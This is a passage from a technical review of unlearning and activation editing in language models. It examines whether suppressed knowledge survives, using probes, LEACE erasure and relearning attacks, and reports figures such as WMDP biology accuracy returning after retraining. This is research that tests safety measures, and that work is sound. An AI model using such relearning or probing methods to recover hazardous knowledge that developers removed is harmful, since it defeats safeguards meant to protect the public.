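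Their argument supports the claims that an ablation with no effect does not prove the model ignores a feature, and that steering can reveal behaviours a direction can promote or suppress. It does not show that the unedited model uses the feature to produce those behaviours, since steering may activate a mechanism that was idle. A claim that the edit suppresses a capability does not need this argument, because researchers can observe whether the edited model still answers. The argument also does not support a claim that the capability was removed, because it concerns only what happens while the edit is running.

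Setting all the related biology features to 0 together would test more directly whether redundancy explains why zeroing feature 9163 had no effect. A change in the answer would support that explanation. If the model still answered correctly, redundancy among those features could not explain the original result.

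## Tests for knowledge that remains after the intervention

Because an activation edit leaves the weights unchanged, switching it off restores the original behaviour. *CRISP* (2025), a paper on lasting unlearning with SAEs, criticises negative clamping for this reason, particularly for models whose weights become public. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), which edits image generators, treats users' ability to reverse the edit as an advantage.

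Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal as a condition on the weights. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal requires

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

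where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. An activation edit has $U(\theta) = \theta$, so the weights reveal exactly as much about $Y$ as before, whatever the replacement value and however low the score.

### Claims about a system and claims about a model

A claim of suppression can still be true of a deployed system, which includes both the model and the edit. If the edit always runs and the developer keeps the weights secret, users cannot switch the edit off. The relevant tests are those a user could run, such as rephrasing a question or, if the developer sells fine-tuning, retraining the model with the edit in place.

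Unlearning methods that change the weights support a stronger claim, about the model itself. Researchers can't refute this claim by switching the intervention off, so they have to look for surviving knowledge. They can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read the knowledge from the model's activations, or make a small change to the model and see whether the behaviour comes back.

### A small network with known features

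Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tried both approaches on a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present on 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. An encoder $E$ turns the features $x$ into a hidden state $h = Ex$, and the output for feature B is

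$$\hat x_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_B \cdot h + b_B)$$

In the main experiments, features A and B lie along the same axis of the hidden state but point in opposite directions. After the network had learned to reconstruct all the features, Samanta and colleagues trained it to keep B near zero in its output while still reconstructing the others. They held the encoder fixed so that B's signal would remain in the hidden state, to see which tests would find it.

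Samanta and colleagues measured AUROC, here the probability that B's output is higher on a random input with B than on one without it. It was 0.853 before suppression in a group of 30 networks, and 0.505, close to chance, after suppression in the main group of 100. They then restored a single number, the bias $b_B$, to a value saved before suppression, and AUROC rose to 0.815. The recovery was useful but incomplete. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

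The saved bias adds the same constant on every input, so the ability to detect B must have come from the hidden state and the output weights. The bias therefore does not weaken the evidence as a value from outside the suppressed network normally would. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, copied in feature values that contained the bird information.

### Why a recovery test needs inputs without the feature

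A second patch replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. This also made B's output larger, but AUROC fell to 0.159, far below chance.

The reason lies in the number that enters the ReLU. If B alone is present with strength $m$, that number is $qm + b_B$, and $q$ was positive in all 100 networks. If A alone is present, it is $-qm + b_B$, because A points the opposite way. Suppression made $b_B$ so negative that the ReLU turned nearly everything into 0. Take $q = 0.5$, $m = 0.8$, a suppressed bias of −1 and a restored bias of 0:

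| Input | Number entering the ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with absolute value | Output with restored bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A only | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

The absolute value produces an output for everything, and the largest output for the input that least resembles B.

A researcher who tested only inputs containing B would have thought the two patches worked equally well. On those inputs, the mean squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.229 with the absolute value and to 0.223 with the restored bias. On inputs without B, the error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.0014 with the restored bias. The same problem exists in language models. If a patched model starts writing about viruses again, the researcher also has to check that it doesn't write about them when asked about bridges, and that its answers change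 when the correct answer changes.

The information was still present despite the low AUROC. As with the earlier gate at −30, reversing the outputs would recover it, raising the AUROC from 0.159 to 0.841, slightly higher than with the restored bias.

The result also depends on which inputs without B the test uses. With the restored bias, AUROC was 0.946 when the test compared B alone with A alone, but 0.840 when unrelated features were also present. A perfect score was never possible because the hidden state receives only the difference between the strengths of B and A, so A alone at 0.3 gives it the same input as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3. The fair standard for recovery is therefore the network's AUROC before suppression, 0.853.

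### Nearly silent outputs and retrained encoders

Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that does not cut negative values off at zero. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before, with AUROC falling only from 0.853 to 0.851. A language model could behave similarly if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.001 and each wrong answer 0.0001. Its replies would almost never contain the right answer, but someone comparing the probabilities could still identify it.

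In a deeper ReLU network with a trainable middle layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Suppression had also changed the middle layer, which neither repair restored.

Training the encoder during suppression, at the same rate as the outputs, produced the largest change. B's direction in the hidden state shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. The table compares four tests, two of which use a probe built from many small decision trees that can detect nonlinear patterns.

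| Test | AUROC, encoder fixed | AUROC, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output with restored bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Tree probe, with noise added to the hidden state | 0.915 | 0.502 |

The restored bias and the linear probe both suggest that B was deleted, but the tree probe still detects it. A likely explanation is that about 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features. On those inputs the hidden state is exactly zero unless B is present, so even a tiny nonzero value reveals B. A probe that used only this clue would reach an AUROC of about 0.68. The result with noise is consistent with this explanation, since a little noise would hide such a small value. Strictly, the information is still there, but a later layer would have to amplify it enormously to use it.

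Most of the shrinking did not come from the penalty on B. When Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed networks and trained only the 15 other outputs, B's direction shrank to 0.0025. It kept its full length when they did the same with B set to zero in every input. B is unrelated to the other features, so whatever it adds to their outputs is an error. Under simplifying assumptions, the loss on those outputs is

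$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

where $v$ is B's direction, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the parts of $v$ that disturb them and leaves any other part alone. Changing the weights can therefore weaken a feature in a way that no activation edit does. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models works like this.

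### What a guarantee against linear predictors covers

Some methods come with a proof that certain probes will fail. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to edit activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept, such as a word's grammatical gender, better than a constant guess. The paper shows that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept.

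Half of the proof is short. Let $Z$ be the concept and $b + Wh$ a linear prediction from the activation $h$. For any convex loss $\mathcal{L}$, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class average (Jensen's inequality):

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + Wh,\, Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z],\, Z)\big]$$

If every class has the same average, the prediction on the right is the same for all of them, so the best linear predictor is no better than a constant.

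For a yes-or-no concept, the edit amounts to mean ablation of one coordinate. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then finds the direction in which the two class averages differ. It sets the coordinate along that direction to its overall mean and undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that meet the condition, this one changes the activations least on average.

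The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose an activation is +8 or −8, equally often, on text about viruses and 0 on everything else. The activation averages 0 on both kinds of text, so the edit changes nothing, but a classifier that squares the activation detects text about viruses every time. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could do the same.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe two further gaps. The proof applies to the data used to compute the edit and does not automatically extend to new data. A linear probe scoring at chance on the original data is not evidence of removal, because the method guarantees that score. Information can also survive within groups. Working with chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased information about the presence of a chest tube, which is associated with a collapsed lung, but a classifier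 could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

A small calculation shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one. If the activations revealed nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, a linear score would average $s_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $s_0$ for the rest, tube or no tube. The averages for the two tube groups would then differ by

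$$(0.8\,s_1 + 0.2\,s_0) - (0.2\,s_1 + 0.8\,s_0) = 0.6\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

LEACE forces this difference to zero, so $s_1 = s_0$ and the score no longer separates the diagnoses. An edit that satisfies LEACE's condition but keeps a linear signal for the diagnosis must leave the tube detectable within the diagnosis groups.

Erasure also has a cost when two features share a direction. In Samanta and colleagues' networks, LEACE reduced the AUROC for B to 0.502 but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. If the cosine between the two directions is $\rho$, a linear edit that deletes B and preserves A exactly must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

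$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

This is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. No such edit exists when the directions coincide or are exactly opposite. LEACE is guaranteed to defeat linear predictors of the erased concept with the smallest possible change, but that guarantee does not cover A. If a capability declines after a researcher erases a concept, the cause may be damage to a neighbouring concept.

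### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had earlier used erasure to test whether a model relies on a property. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and then set the activations to zero along the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94% before the erasure. They measured it again afterward and compared the result with its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

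| Erased property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

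A probe identified the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but erasing that information didn't hurt the model's performance. Finding information with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses it at that point. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

To remove grammatical dependencies, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting random dimensions was nearly as harmful, so most of the damage was not specific to dependencies. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the erased labels again and retrained the final step. Word-prediction accuracy rose to 97% for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for dependencies, so the dependency edit had also destroyed other information.

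Elazar and colleagues argue that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to find. This holds only if the rest of the model can extract no more information than the probe can. Deeb and Roger report that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though other methods still elicit the knowledge. A probe reads activations at one location in the model, on chosen inputs. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving a fact, the fact may never appear in those activations, even though the weights still hold it.

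Other studies compare activations before and after unlearning without training a probe. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that the activations stay very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge only near the output, and concludes that the model still encodes the sensitive knowledge largely intact. This similarity is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because a change that hardly affects overall similarity could still destroy one fact.

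### Retraining on separate facts

Deeb and Roger tested whether knowledge remains in the weights after unlearning. They took facts that have little to do with each other, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help in predicting the year of another, so retraining should not teach the model the held-out answers. But if unlearning had only suppressed facts of this kind in the model's output, retraining on some of them might bring back the others.

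In 2024, they applied the test to three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio, called the recovery rate, includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, random guessing would score 25%, giving a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below 88%.

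In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer methods with Llama 3.1 8B. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which activations vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Two additions to RMU, called CIR and MCU, steer unlearning away from these directions. The table shows accuracy on questions about the years in which events happened.

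| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 68.4% | Not reported |
| RMU | 56.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 57.1% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 57.2% | 31.7% | 33.7% |

Plain RMU and the version with both additions scored almost the same after unlearning, but were 30 points apart after identical retraining. The gap was smaller on two sets of WMDP questions, but in the same direction.

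Retraining can restore removed knowledge even without facts of the same kind. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on general instructions brought back news content that the model had supposedly forgotten. The paper describes overlap between the instructions and the news articles as unlikely.

### Ruling out new learning

Accuracy can also rise because retraining taught the model the material again. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, reduced the 6-billion-parameter Yi model's accuracy on a set of texts and then retrained it on the same texts. With two of the six methods, accuracy returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. They call such forgetting reversible, but a model that had lost the texts could have learned them again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses a safer design, retraining on 10% or 30% of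 the forgotten material and testing on the rest.

Retraining a model on some questions and testing it on others does not always show whether knowledge remained after the intervention. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a small model older than the TOFU benchmark, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

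The natural control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) says that, ideally, a model retrained from scratch without the data should not produce it after harmless fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger ran this kind of control with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the retraining, not much above guessing.

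Xiao and colleagues report no such control for the years of events, but the same retraining raised the most resistant model's score by only 2 points, which partly substitutes for one. If the retraining facts had revealed the test facts, that model should have improved as well, unless unlearning had also damaged its ability to learn them. Most of plain RMU's 31-point rise is therefore probably recovered knowledge.

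*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports results that are harder to interpret. Most methods lowered accuracy on the material to be unlearned to below 0.4, compared with 0.35 for guessing. After five rounds of retraining on similar but distinct data, accuracy rose to about 0.5 for those methods but stayed below 0.4 for the paper's own method. Retraining also improved accuracy on material the models were meant to keep, so some of the rise may reflect a general recovery in performance.

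Invented facts allow the cleanest control, but they may be a poor guide to real ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process images and text, and found that knowledge added by fine-tuning disappears much faster than knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger saw a similar difference, with a recovery rate below 35% on their invented birthdays for two of the three methods.

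*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly may still answer correctly by deriving it from related facts. In that case the capability has survived, whether or not the weights still store the fact.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to any retraining because it produces a new model instead of testing the unlearned one. That paper changes only the prompt and still recovers some of the knowledge. But prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a copy of a small Llama model that they had trained on the test questions. When placed before the same questions, the prompt raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

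### When retraining does not bring the answer back

If new learning is ruled out, a successful recovery shows that at least the recovered knowledge survived the intervention, but a failed attempt shows only that this procedure did not find any. Deeb and Roger say that their test cannot guarantee removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not help recover the others.

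Deeb and Roger built a difficult case to probe the test's limits. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, while preserving others. The first half therefore still contained the forgotten birthdays. Accuracy on them rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after retraining, so the test found the hidden knowledge. They are unsure how far this result applies to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

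The amount of retraining matters as well. In Xiao and colleagues' theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses after $T$ steps, along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

for some positive constant $c$. If $cT = 3$, retraining reverses 95% of the change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3% along one with variance 0.01. With a hundred times as many steps, the second figure would also reach 95%. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that updates along the low-variance directions would average out, so that even unlimited retraining could not reliably restore them. That argument rests on a linear approximation of the network, and their experiments tested resistance to retraining, not to every other means of recovery.

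A model can also fail the test because it is broken. Xu and colleagues found that repeated unlearning sometimes ruined performance on everything, including material the model was supposed to keep, and that retraining could not repair the damage. Such a model may be unable to learn or express anything, so its failure is weak evidence about the forgotten facts in particular. A researcher can check whether the model can still learn by training it on unrelated new facts.

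The scoring method can also hide a recovery. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions, then scored the same retrained models in two ways. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation. A researcher who used only the second score would have reported that the knowledge had not come back.
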